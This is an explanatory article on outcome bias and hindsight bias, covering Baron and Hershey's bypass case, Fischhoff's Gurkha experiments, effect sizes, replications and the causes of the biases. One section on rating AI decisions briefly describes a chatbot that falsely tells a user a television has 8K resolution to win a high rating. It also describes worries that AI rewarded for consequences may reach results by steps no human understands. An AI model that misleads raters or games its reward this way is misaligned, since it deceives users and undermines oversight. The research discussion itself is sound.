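# Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias in Judging Decisions, Including Decisions by AI

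## What it means to judge a decision after its result is known

Outcome bias and hindsight bias are two errors people make when they judge a decision whose result they already know. Hindsight bias is overestimating, after learning the result, how likely or foreseeable it was. Outcome bias is rating a decision by its result when the result adds nothing relevant to what the judge already knows about the decision. Psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly with short written cases. The errors matter whenever someone reviews a past decision, as in a malpractice suit, an accident inquiry or an annual appraisal. They now matter for artificial intelligence too, because people sometimes rate and investigate the decisions of AI systems after the consequences are known.

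### The bypass patient

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students the case of a 55-year-old man who had to stop work he enjoyed because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The case has two versions, which are identical except that the operation succeeds in one and fails in the other, killing the man.

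Was it a good decision? A simple way to check is to count expected years of life. If the man survives surgery he can expect 15 more years, and if he does not he gets none. Weighting each possibility by its chance gives

0.92 × 15 + 0.08 × 0 = 13.8 years,

against 10 years with pain if he has no operation. Surgery comes out 3.8 years ahead even before anyone counts the relief from pain, and it would stay ahead until the risk of death reached one in three.

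Years are a crude measure, because some people would dread an immediate death far more than this average allows for. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey used a scale that accounts for such preferences. They asked participants to rate "10 more years with pain" on a scale where a successful operation is 100 and death in surgery is 0. With an 8% risk of death, the operation is worth 0.92 × 100 = 92, so a patient should have it only if they rate the painful years below 92. Reasonable people could rate those years above or below 92, and Baron and Hershey chose the 8% risk after pilot tests because it made the decision look difficult.

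But neither calculation depends on what happened to this particular man, so the figure is 13.8 years whether he lives or dies. The participants saw the same odds in both cases, yet on average they rated the physician's decision higher when the patient lived.

### What the physician knew and what the judge knows

People can judge a decision *ex ante*, from the standpoint before its result was known, or *ex post*, from the standpoint afterwards. Judged ex ante, the physician's decision was a bet with a 92% chance of success. Judged ex post, it either allowed the patient to work again or led to his death. Decision analysts have long insisted that only the ex ante view bears on the quality of the choice. Baron and Hershey quote one of them, Ward Edwards, who wrote that a decision "is therefore a bet" and that its quality depends on the stakes and the odds.

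The judge and the decision maker rarely have the same facts, so Baron and Hershey sort the facts by who has them. *Actor information* is what only the decision maker knew at the time, *judge information* is what only the later judge knows, and *joint information* is what both know. In the bypass case, the 8% risk and the life expectancies are joint information, and whether the man survived is judge information. There is no actor information, because the participants have everything relevant that the physician had.

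That last feature matters most because the result could otherwise be evidence about the decision. Suppose the physician had noticed something alarming in the patient's tests and kept quiet about it. An outsider who knew nothing of the tests could fairly treat the death as a clue that something had gone wrong with the decision, and look into it. So when people judge a decision differently because its result was different, they are not always making a mistake. The neutral term for any such difference in judgment is an *outcome effect*. It is outcome bias only when people can learn nothing more about the decision from the result. Baron and Hershey tried to create that situation by making sure the physician had no information that the people judging the decision lacked.

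Hindsight bias concerns how likely an outcome was, rather than how good the decision was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, define it as thinking, once an event is known, that it was easier to predict than it really was. Their example is a voter who gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the presidency when he accepted the nomination in August 2008, and who later decides that the chance must have been at least 80%. The voter's error is using the knowledge of who won to judge the odds as they stood in August.

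Roese and Vohs distinguish learning from bias by how the judge uses knowledge of the result. A doctor who sees a tumour on this year's X-ray should use it to plan treatment. If she then testifies that a colleague ought to have spotted the tumour on last year's X-ray, which looks clean to the unaided eye, she is holding the colleague to a standard that nobody could have met at the time.

The experimental work on this goes back to the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, compares judgment in foresight with judgment in hindsight, where the only difference is that the hindsight judge knows how things turned out. Telling people that an outcome had occurred raised the probability they gave it by an average of 10.8 percentage points. However, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the replication atlas of the open-science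 group FORRT, lists two failed attempts to repeat the study and one successful one.

### Two routes from the result to the verdict

The two biases are easy to run together, since both make a physician look worse after a death. Baron and Hershey separate them with a small diagram, which in slightly simplified wording looks like this:

```
result ───► estimated odds ───► verdict on the decision
   │                                      ▲
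   └──────────────────────────────────────┘
```

Knowing the result can change what the judge thinks the odds were, which then changes the verdict, or it can change the verdict directly without changing that estimate.

Suppose a hospital reviewer, Alice, hears that the bypass patient died but has no figure for the risk. If the death leads her to guess that the risk was 20%, she will calculate that the operation offered 12 expected years instead of 13.8, and the decision will seem less clearly right than it was. If she guesses 40%, she will calculate only 9 years, and the operation will look like a mistake. Her reasoning from the odds to the verdict is sound, but her estimate of the odds is wrong. If knowing about the death made that estimate higher than it would otherwise have been, the cause is hindsight bias.

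Alice's colleague Bob shows outcome bias. He has the 8% figure on the chart in front of him, believes it, and can do the calculation, but he still rates the physician lower because the patient died. A written record of the odds would correct Alice's judgment but not Bob's.

Baron and Hershey wanted to study Bob's error, so they told participants the probabilities. Outside the laboratory, the two routes can operate together and distort a judgment more than either would alone. Even in the laboratory they are not perfectly separated, because, as Baron and Hershey concede, participants may not have believed what they read about the physician's information. A participant who suspected that the physician knew of some extra danger would be judging the decision by different odds, which is the route the experiment was meant to exclude. Baron and Hershey argue that the judgment would still be biased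 if the participant had no good reason for the suspicion.

### How experimenters measure the biases

Most of the evidence on outcome bias comes from experiments that present the same decision with different results. In a *between-subjects* design, each participant sees one version of the case. For example, the experimenter randomly assigns some participants to read that a patient lived and others to read that he died, then compares the two groups' average answers. In a *within-subjects* design, each participant sees all versions, and the experimenter compares each person's answers across versions.

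A within-subjects design needs fewer people and picks up smaller effects, because differences in temperament between participants drop out of the comparison. But people notice what the experimenter has changed. Baron and Hershey used this design for the bypass case and placed the matching versions as far apart in the questionnaire as they could, yet many of their 20 participants said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) reports a similar pattern across economics, where people generally behave more rationally when they can compare the conditions side by side. So a within-subjects study is likely to understate how strongly a result sways someone who has heard only one ending, such as a juror or a member of a hospital board. Partly for that reason, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*,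 switched to a between-subjects design when they repeated the bypass case with 692 people online.

Separate groups may not use the rating scale in the same way, which makes their ratings hard to compare. The textbook chapter *Experimental Design* describes a demonstration in which the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group to rate how large the number 9 is on a scale from 1 to 10 and another group to rate 221. The average rating was 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221, although nobody who saw both numbers would rate 9 as larger. Presumably, people compared 9 with other single-digit numbers and 221 with other three-digit numbers.

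Studies of hindsight bias use their own versions of these designs. In what Roese and Vohs call the memory design, a football fan estimates the home team's chances before the match and later tries to recall that estimate. In the hypothetical design, one group learns the final score and tries to estimate the team's chances as if they didn't know it, while another group makes the estimate without learning the score.

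To compare results across studies with different scales, researchers often use *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within each group. Suppose people rate the physician from −3 to 3, the standard deviation is 1.5 points, and the average rating is 0.75 points higher when the patient lives. Then d is 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means that a random person who read that the patient lived will give a higher rating than a random person who read that the patient died about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

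In their version of the bypass case, Aiyer and colleagues found values from 0.77 to 1.1, which are large by this convention. The convention is only a rough guide, though. Jacob Cohen, who proposed it, called his thresholds arbitrary, as *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out, and *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites figures from social psychology in which 0.65 already counts as large. Lakens (2013) also warns in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that researchers calculate d in several ways, which is especially relevant to this subject. In within-subjects studies, they often divide by the spread of the differences between each person's scores instead of the spread of the scores themselves. A d calculated this way is not directly comparable to a d from a between-subjects study.

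### Judging what an AI system does

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which lets it write answers, advice and computer code. Prediction alone does not make the answers helpful, so developers usually train the model further on human ratings. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure before criticising it. People compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will pick, and adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Some methods skip the reward model and learn from the comparisons directly. In either case, the language model tends to produce more of whatever the raters tend to reward.

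The timing of the rating therefore matters a good deal. *Approval-time feedback* is a rating given before the consequences of the AI's output are known, and *consequence-based feedback* is a rating or reward given after the real or simulated consequences are known.

Liang and colleagues worry about ratings given before the result is known. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot wrongly assures her that a certain set has it. She leaves happy and gives the chatbot a high rating. Her rating rests on her prediction of how the purchase will go, which the chatbot has just influenced. Training on such ratings can reward a model for raising users' hopes. Liang and colleagues propose showing the evaluator a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for the rating, so that she doesn't have to guess how it will go.

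Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the opposite view, at least for future systems far more capable than humans. They want an overseer to reward each action for how useful it looks in advance, without directly observing what it led to. They worry that an AI rewarded for consequences may learn to reach good-looking results through steps that no human understands or would accept. They admit that their approach could also reject good actions. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve moves in advance would probably have rejected it.

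Some researchers already grade AI decisions by their consequences. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) put language models in charge of buying produce for a simulated wholesaler and score each run once, after 90 days, on the change in the value of the business. Some quarters are calm. In others, customers who receive short deliveries cut their later orders, and in some of those the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. The buyer sees the same information on the first morning in every case. Bansal and colleagues also tested a fixed buying rule that never adapts, which earned an average of $10,051 in the calm quarters and $4,592 in the others. Part of that gap reflects a fault in the rule, because a better buyer would have adapted, and part reflects the harder conditions. The score therefore mixes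 the quality of the choices with the circumstances, even though it is calculated by a formula and not by a person whose memory or wish to blame could distort it.

Human judges are also prone to the two biases. Suppose the bypass patient asks a language model whether to have the operation, and the model gives the odds and recommends it. Someone who rates the advice that afternoon has only the odds and the reasoning to go on, and may miss a confident error. A year later, a rater can find out whether the advice was wrong about pain relief or left out a long and miserable recovery, and whether the man lived. If he died, she may feel that the danger was obvious from the start, or she may accept that the risk was 8% and still give the advice a low mark. Knowing the consequences gives her more information but also exposes her to both biases. It is an open question how far the people who train and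 review AI systems can use that information without letting it distort their verdict on the decision.

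## Hindsight bias: how much a known result inflates its apparent likelihood

Alice, the hospital reviewer, guessed the risk of a bypass operation after hearing that the patient had died. In 1975, Fischhoff tried to measure how large this kind of error is, with three experiments on students in Israel. *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007) credits his paper with starting the field, and most later work still uses some version of his method.

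### The Gurkha war

In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that broke out in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought bravely, and the mountains suited their raids. Most of the British commanders were used to the plains and suffered minor defeats. The students then estimated the probability of each of four possible endings, with the four estimates adding up to 100%.

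One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage plus a final sentence that presented one of the endings as fact. In reality the British won, so three of those four groups read a false ending. This was a useful trick, because it let Fischhoff check whether any ending, true or not, would seem likelier to people who believed it. These are the averages from one run, with 20 English-speaking students in each group:

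| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this ending happened | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 |

The other passages covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy patients. Fischhoff ran the Gurkha and Atlanta stories twice with different classes, making six runs with 24 endings and about 370 students. Students who believed an ending had happened rated it as more likely in all 24 cases. The shift averaged 10.8 points across the six runs. It averaged 13.5 points in the four runs whose figures he printed, so it must have averaged only about 5.4 in the other two.

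Fischhoff also compared the odds, which rose from roughly 1:2 to 4:3 for a British victory. Across all the endings, reading that something had happened about doubled its judged odds, and the increase was larger for endings that had looked unlikely. Fischhoff named this effect "creeping determinism", though only 2.1% of the students who read an ending called it inevitable by giving it a 100% chance.

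The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In a Hebrew-speaking class, it scored 4.28 among students who read no ending, 5.78 among those who read that the British had won and 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. So a reviewer who knows the result may misjudge how relevant the evidence was, as well as how likely the result was.

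None of this is obviously a mistake. The students had to judge how probable each ending was given the passage, and someone who reads that the British won has arguably learned something about wars of this kind. Fischhoff conceded this, so in his next experiment he asked a question for which that defence is weaker.

### Trying to set the ending aside

This time 80 students read all four stories, each with an ending, and were asked to answer as if they didn't know what had happened. In 13 of 16 cases they still gave the ending a higher probability than students who hadn't been told it, and the average shift was 9.2 points. The instruction to ignore the ending may have helped slightly, but the difference from the earlier average of 10.8 could be due to chance. The students' relevance ratings also shifted. Those who read that the British won believed they would have seen the importance of the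 officers' caution without knowing the result.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Fischhoff reused the answers of students from the first experiment as the comparison group, and some of them attended a different university. Also, the Gurkha story, which had produced a strong effect before, produced almost none this time. The shifts for its four endings were 0.4, −1.8, −2.8 and 8.8 points, an average of about 1, whereas each of the psychotherapy cases averaged more than 13. Fischhoff saw no reason for this other than sampling error.

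The third experiment asked 94 students to guess how students at other universities, who did not know the ending, had answered. Some of the 94 had read an ending and some had not. Those who had not came within 3.5 points, on average, of the answers uninformed students had given in the first experiment. Those who had read an ending overestimated the probability that the other students had assigned to it in 14 of 16 cases, by an average of 8.7 points. Alice is in much the same position when she asks how the operation looked to the physician.

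### Remembering a forecast

People in Fischhoff's three experiments had to imagine not knowing the outcome. His paper also summarises a study he and Ruth Beyth published the same year, which tested whether people could remember their own earlier estimates. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated how likely various events were, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao or visiting Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They also said which events they thought had happened. This matters because people who missed the news couldn't be swayed by it.

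People remembered their probability estimates as higher than they really were for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not. Forgetting alone would not have produced this pattern.

People also remembered few surprises. Many events they had at first called very unlikely did take place, but they believed that almost none of the events they remembered calling unlikely had happened. Someone who recalls no surprises has little reason to expect any, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats this sort of failure to see how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence.

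### Turning the answers into a score

The Gurkha experiments use the hypothetical design and the Nixon study uses the memory design, and they produce different kinds of score. Take a football match that the home team wins. Under the hypothetical design, fans who do not know the result give the home team a 40% chance on average. Other fans, who know it won but try to answer as if they didn't, say 49%. The bias score is

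49 − 40 = 9 points.

The score can be calculated only for groups, because each fan answered only once. It is meaningful only if random assignment made the groups alike to begin with.

Under the memory design, each person gets a score. Carol says 40% before the match and later remembers saying 46%. Her score is how much closer to the result her memory has moved:

|original − result| − |recalled − result|,

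where the result counts as 100 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For Carol that is 60 − 54 = 6 points. Had the team lost and had she remembered saying 35%, her score would be 40 − 35 = 5. The formula also works for quantities. Blank and colleagues mention studies in which people learned that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres high and then remembered their guesses as closer to 300 than they had been. Someone who guessed 200 and remembers 230 gets 100 − 70 = 30 metres.

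An average memory score may not describe any individual fan. If six out of ten fans recall their estimates exactly and the other four drift by 15 points, the average drift is 6 points. Forgetting can also be mistaken for hindsight bias. Suppose a fan estimated 5%, forgot that number and now guesses that it was 30%. If the team won, he scores 25 points even if the result didn't affect his guess. A comparison group that tries to recall its estimates without learning the result shows how much of the drift comes from forgetting.

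Blank and colleagues treat distorted probability estimates and distorted memories as separate forms of hindsight bias that may have different causes. A finding from a study of one therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

### The average effect across studies

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the result and the judgment, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a d of 0.39, with a margin of error from 0.36 to 0.42. The two figures are close, though the reviews probably share many studies. At a d of 0.39, a randomly chosen person who knows the result has about a 61% chance of rating it as more likely than a randomly chosen person who doesn't.

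The effect varies systematically around the average. Both reviews found larger effects with "almanac" questions, general-knowledge questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. The overall average may therefore overstate the bias in cases that hospital boards and courts judge, such as a patient's death, which is both a real event and a bad outcome. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found that the effect depended on how familiar people were with the task.

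Guilbault and colleagues found that attempts to increase hindsight bias succeeded, but studies that tried to reduce it found effects no smaller than those in the other studies.

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called the effect small and thought it might be less worrying than the literature assumed. Whether it matters depends on how close the decision was. The largest shift in Fischhoff's first experiment was 23.4 percentage points. If hindsight added that much to the true risk in the bypass case, surgery would still give 10.3 expected years of life, compared with 10 without it, so a reviewer who did the calculation would still approve of the operation.

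Hindsight bias changes more verdicts when reviewers' risk estimates are close to the level at which they would condemn a decision. Suppose reviewers condemn a decision whenever they put its risk above some threshold, and their estimates form a bell curve centred half a standard deviation below it. About 31% will condemn the decision without knowing the result. If learning the result raises every estimate by 0.39 standard deviations, about 46% will. If the curve is instead centred two standard deviations below the threshold, the same shift raises the figure from 2% to 5%. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimate that the share of people who might decide differently because of the bias ranges from 0% to somewhere between 7% and 27%, depending on the task and on what people learn about the outcome.

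Both averages may also be too high, because journals prefer positive findings and only 12 of the 95 studies in the later review were unpublished. Repeating the original work with more people could help check this.

### Repeating the 1975 experiment

Replications so far have produced conflicting results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students had to ignore the ending. With 890 participants, they found an average d of 0.60, well above the pooled estimates. In *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil, registering their plan in advance. They found no statistically significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who didn't, meaning that chance could explain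 any difference they saw. FORRT lists this study and a 2024 study by Pinto as failed replications.

The two failures may not be independent, because both reports could come from one project. Both studies also looked at symptoms of depression, and the sentence FORRT quotes from Pinto differs by only one word from the sentence in which Seda and colleagues report their main result. It seems safer to count one clear failure than two unless someone shows that the studies are separate.

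Sample size explains at most part of the conflict. Suppose both teams copied Fischhoff's layout, so that everyone read every story and a fifth of the participants read each story without an ending. Chen and colleagues would have had about 178 people per group, and Seda and colleagues about 86. If the true effect were 0.39, a single comparison between two groups would be significant about 96% of the time in the larger study and 73% of the time in the smaller one. Seda and colleagues could therefore have missed an effect of average size in any one comparison, but they would almost never have missed one of 0.60. By the same calculation, Fischhoff, with groups of about 20, would have detected an effect of 0.39 only about a quarter of the time. Yet 22 of the 24 shifts in his first experiment were significant, so either the effect was far larger among his students than in later studies or he was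 lucky.

The main test in the Seda study was whether the groups differed significantly, and that yes-or-no result makes the disagreement look a little starker than it is. When the team pooled all its comparisons in an exploratory analysis, it found a d of 0.12, a very small effect in the direction Fischhoff predicted, though still far below 0.60. The published margin of error, 0.07 to 0.37, is lopsided in a way that suggests a misprint, so it is hard to say how firmly the data rule out a larger effect.

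The materials are another possible explanation. Chen and colleagues describe their replication as very close and Seda and colleagues describe theirs as direct, so neither team set out to change much. But the Brazilian participants presumably read translations, and a story can lose its effect with a new audience, as the Gurkha story did between two groups of students in Fischhoff's own research. A replication that relied on that story could easily find no effect. Neutral endings are a less likely explanation, since Guilbault and colleagues found that they are associated with larger effects.

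The team behind the successful study does not seem to succeed every time. Gilad Feldman, who co-wrote that study, also co-wrote Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, which covers repeats of 28 classic findings by a group based at the University of Hong Kong. Sixteen of the repeats worked. The same paper notes that effects in large replication projects in social psychology have come out at about half their original size, so some shrinkage here would be normal.

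The conflict casts doubt on the size of one effect, which is how far people fail when they read a short story with a known ending and try to answer as if they did not know it. Chen and colleagues and Seda and colleagues both repeated only the second of Fischhoff's experiments. Their disagreement doesn't bear directly on the first, where nobody had to ignore anything, or on the third, where students guessed what others had said. It is even less relevant to people's memory of their own estimates, where studies using other materials continue to provide evidence. According to *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, for example, Groß, Kreis and colleagues found in 2023 that people misremembered their estimates after learning the true values, and even after learning only the values of other, similar objects.

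No one has yet explained why two similar experiments gave such different answers. Fischhoff's own figures ranged from slightly below zero to more than 20 points, depending on the story, the ending and the class, so his figure of about ten points is not a fixed correction that a reviewer could subtract from her estimate of the risk.

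## Why hindsight bias occurs

Fischhoff's stories produced shifts of very different sizes, and one reason may be that hindsight bias has several causes. Blank and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains all of its forms. In most theories, though, a person learns a result, the result changes what she remembers or how she understands the situation, and she then reconstructs her earlier judgment from that changed memory or understanding.

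*Hindsight Bias From 3 to 95 Years of Age* (Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of Sally, who guesses that a piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88, and later recalls having guessed 75. Her original guess was off by 38 keys, and the guess she remembers is 25 keys closer to the truth. She may have forgotten her guess and worked backwards from 88, or she may have learned something about pianos that makes 75 seem like a number she would have said.

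### Three components

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components. *Memory distortion* is misremembering one's earlier judgment. *Inevitability* is the belief that the event had to happen, which researchers measure by asking whether any other outcome was possible in the circumstances. *Foreseeability* is the belief that one could have predicted the event. For example, an investor shows it by agreeing that a stock's performance was easy to predict when she bought it.

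Roese and Vohs assign different causes to each component of hindsight bias. Failed recall and updated knowledge mainly distort memory. Sensemaking, or working out a causal story, mainly makes an event look inevitable. People's belief that they could have foreseen the event depends mostly on their motives and on how easily an explanation comes to mind. In several studies, people who had to give two reasons for what had happened showed more hindsight bias than people who had to give ten. Ten reasons are hard to find, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the result had not been so obvious. The effect disappeared when experimenters encouraged people to attribute the difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

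If the components of hindsight bias have different causes, one should sometimes occur without another. Blank and Nestler found in 2006 that people saw the fate of Leipzig's bid to host the Olympics as both inevitable and unforeseeable. These beliefs are compatible, since facts that no outsider knew might have decided the outcome in advance. In 2010, Nestler, Blank and Egloff added experimental evidence that the components have different causes, although Roese and Vohs still call the evidence sparse.

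Roese and Vohs also think the components are stacked, so believing you foresaw an event tends to make it seem inevitable, but not the other way round. The Leipzig result fits this, but the stacking may be too strict, because a fan can think the favourite's win was easy to foresee without thinking it was certain. The difference between foreseeable and inevitable matters to a hospital reviewer like Alice, who could conclude that the bypass patient's death was inevitable and still doubt that the physician could have foreseen it.

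### Forgetting an estimate and rebuilding it

Sally's wrong answer could come from either of two steps. Learning the 88 may have made her forget the 50, or she may have forgotten it anyway and let the 88 influence her when she tried to work out what she had said. Erdfelder and Buchner (1998), in *Decomposing the hindsight bias*, separate these steps with a multinomial processing tree, a branching diagram in which every branch has a probability. The model has 13 parameters. Four of them do most of the work, and Coolin, Erdfelder and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining individual differences in cognitive processes underlying hindsight bias*, define them roughly as follows:

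- *rC* is the probability of recalling the original estimate on a control question, whose answer the person has not learned.
- *rE* is the probability of recalling it on a question whose answer she has learned.
- *b* is the probability that, if she fails to recall her estimate, she rebuilds it with a bias toward the correct answer.
- *c* is the probability that a biased reconstruction simply copies the correct answer.

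For Sally, who has learned the answer, a simplified tree looks like this:

```
├─ recalls her estimate (rE) ──────────► says 50
└─ fails to recall it (1 − rE)
     ├─ biased rebuilding (b)
     │    ├─ copies the answer (c) ────► says 88
     │    └─ drifts toward it (1 − c) ─► says, e.g., 75
     └─ unbiased rebuilding (1 − b) ───► could land on either side of 50
```

Suppose rE is 0.35, b is 0.40 and c is 0.10. The probability that Sally forgets her estimate, rebuilds it with a bias and drifts toward the answer without copying it is

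0.65 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.234.

Assume that all of these answers fall between 50 and 88. Some unbiased guesses will too, and if 30% of them do, they add 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.117, for a total of 0.351. A third of the answers that look like hindsight bias would then be unbiased guesses that landed in that range by chance. The control questions help to estimate that share.

To fit the model, researchers record only the rank order of the original estimate, the recalled estimate and the correct answer. They then find the probabilities that best reproduce how often each order occurs. A recalled estimate of 51 therefore counts the same as one of 87, so the model measures how often people are biased but not by how much.

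Most of the bias seems to enter when people reconstruct an estimate they can't recall. Coolin and colleagues cite a review of 34 experimental conditions in which learning the answer lowered the chance of recalling the original estimate by only 3 percentage points on average. Bernstein and colleagues studied 194 people aged 3 to 95 and found a drop of about 5 points. That drop was not statistically significant in any of the eight age groups, while biased reconstruction was significant in five.

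Forgetting still matters, because people who remember their original estimate don't need to reconstruct it. Older adults usually show more hindsight bias than younger ones. But the DFG's *Altersunterschiede im Rückschaufehler Erwachsener*, a summary of a German research project, reports that the difference disappeared when researchers made younger people wait long enough to forget as much as the older people had.

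### Rebuilding from changed knowledge

The tree shows where the bias enters but not why a rebuilt estimate moves toward the correct answer. *Hindsight Bias: A By-product of Knowledge Updating* (Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) proposes a model called RAFT to explain this. In this model, people update their knowledge after learning an answer, then repeat the original judgment with the updated knowledge. They judge using a rule called Take The Best, which compares two options on the most useful clue first and stops as soon as a clue favours one of them.

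Suppose Dan has to say whether Hamburg or Heidelberg is larger. His best clue is whether a city has a major football club, but he isn't sure whether either city does. His next clue is whether it has a famous university. He knows that Heidelberg has one, so he picks it. Then he learns that Hamburg is larger, and his vague idea that Hamburg has a major club becomes a belief. A week later he can't remember his answer, so he goes through the clues again. The football clue now favours Hamburg, and he concludes that he must have said Hamburg.

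Hoffrage and colleagues found that helping people recall their knowledge reduced the bias, as one would expect if the bias comes from the information people reason from. But RAFT was designed for choices between two options, so it doesn't directly cover Sally's guess.

*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) describes a model called SARA that does cover quantities. In this model, learning the answer strengthens some associations in memory, and the answer then biases the memory search toward related material. For example, Sally might have reached her first estimate of 50 by averaging three half-remembered numbers, 30, 50 and 70. After she learns that a piano has 88 keys, higher numbers come to mind more easily. If she now retrieves 65, 75 and 85, her average is 75.

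A simpler possibility is anchoring, in which Sally starts from 88 and does not adjust far enough back toward her old guess. In *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, Kreis, Pachur and Groß tested whether anchoring or updated knowledge explains the bias. They asked 292 people to estimate the populations of 32 countries, then divided the participants into four groups. The first group saw the true populations of those countries, and the second saw the populations of other countries. The third saw the same numbers as the first but believed they were film budgets, and the fourth saw no figures. If any number can act as an anchor, the film budgets should also have distorted people's memories, but only the first two groups showed hindsight bias.

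The experiment does not rule out every kind of anchoring. As Kreis and colleagues point out, people might have used one country's population as an anchor for a similar country's. *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation* (Groß, Kreis and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment, along with another in which learning the true values also improved people's estimates for new countries.

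*On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation* (Kreis, 2025) includes a replication in which 300 people estimated the sugar content of foods. After people learned the true values, the estimates they recalled were on average 2.9 grams closer to the truth than their original ones. After they learned the values for other foods, the shift was 2.3 grams. The same numbers had no such effect when the experimenters presented them as the longitudes of European cities.

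Updated knowledge probably explains only part of hindsight bias. People's estimates for new foods improved by 6.6 grams in the first group and 3.7 in the second, much more than their memories of their original estimates shifted. If people had recalled those estimates by judging each food again, the two changes should have been about equal. Kreis suggests that traces of the original estimate may limit how far the recalled one shifts.

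These experiments also broaden the usual meaning of hindsight bias, because the second group's memories shifted toward results that group never learned. Neither experiment tested forecasts of events, but if the finding applies to those too, Alice could misremember how risky she had thought an operation was just from reading about other patients' deaths.

### Finding a cause for a surprise

RAFT and SARA deal mainly with memory. Blank and Nestler's causal-model theory concerns the feeling that an event was inevitable, which it traces to the search for causes that follows a surprise. Suppose Alice expected the bypass patient to live. His death surprises her, so she looks for a cause. She notices an old remark about breathlessness, connects it with the death and gives less weight to his good test results. The death now seems to have been likely. This account fits Fischhoff's finding that knowing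 the ending changes which facts people consider relevant.

The story Alice builds is probably too simple. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people looking ahead can appreciate how many causes might lead to many outcomes, but when they look back at one outcome, they settle on a few causes or even just one. Even imagining a different outcome can strengthen the bias if it suggests a cause for the actual one. A tennis fan who thinks "if she had trained harder, she would have won" has found an explanation that makes the defeat look predictable.

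If Alice finds no cause, she may remain surprised. Mark Pezzo, whose work the theory builds on, distinguishes people's initial surprise from the surprise that remains after they try to explain the result. If much of it remains, they should show little hindsight bias or even the reverse, and think that they would never have guessed. Calvillo and Gomes found a similar pattern in 2011, when they asked people who had already seen an animated car crash to judge when someone else would see it coming. Unsurprising crashes produced no hindsight bias, while moderately surprising ones did. With highly surprising crashes, people thought others would notice the danger later than they themselves had.

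Searching for causes should also take effort. In a 2008 experiment by Nestler, Blank and von Collani, people showed hindsight bias while keeping two digits in mind but not while keeping eight. This seems to conflict with Fischhoff's original suggestion that people absorb a result automatically. But Bernstein and colleagues note in their 2016 review that people had to remember the digits both when they learned the answer and when they tried to recall their estimate, so the experiment doesn't show which step takes effort.

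### Comparing the predictions

The accounts make different predictions in some situations and none in others. The entries on discredited results are inferences from how each account works.

| Situation | Multinomial model | RAFT and SARA | Causal-model theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person recalls her estimate | No memory distortion | No memory distortion, because she has nothing to rebuild | The event may still seem inevitable |
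| The result is surprising | No prediction | Depends on which facts come to mind | More bias if she can explain it, little or reversed bias if she can't |
| She learns that the result was false | No prediction, but the model can show which step changes | Some bias remains if her knowledge stays changed | Some bias remains if her explanation still seems plausible |

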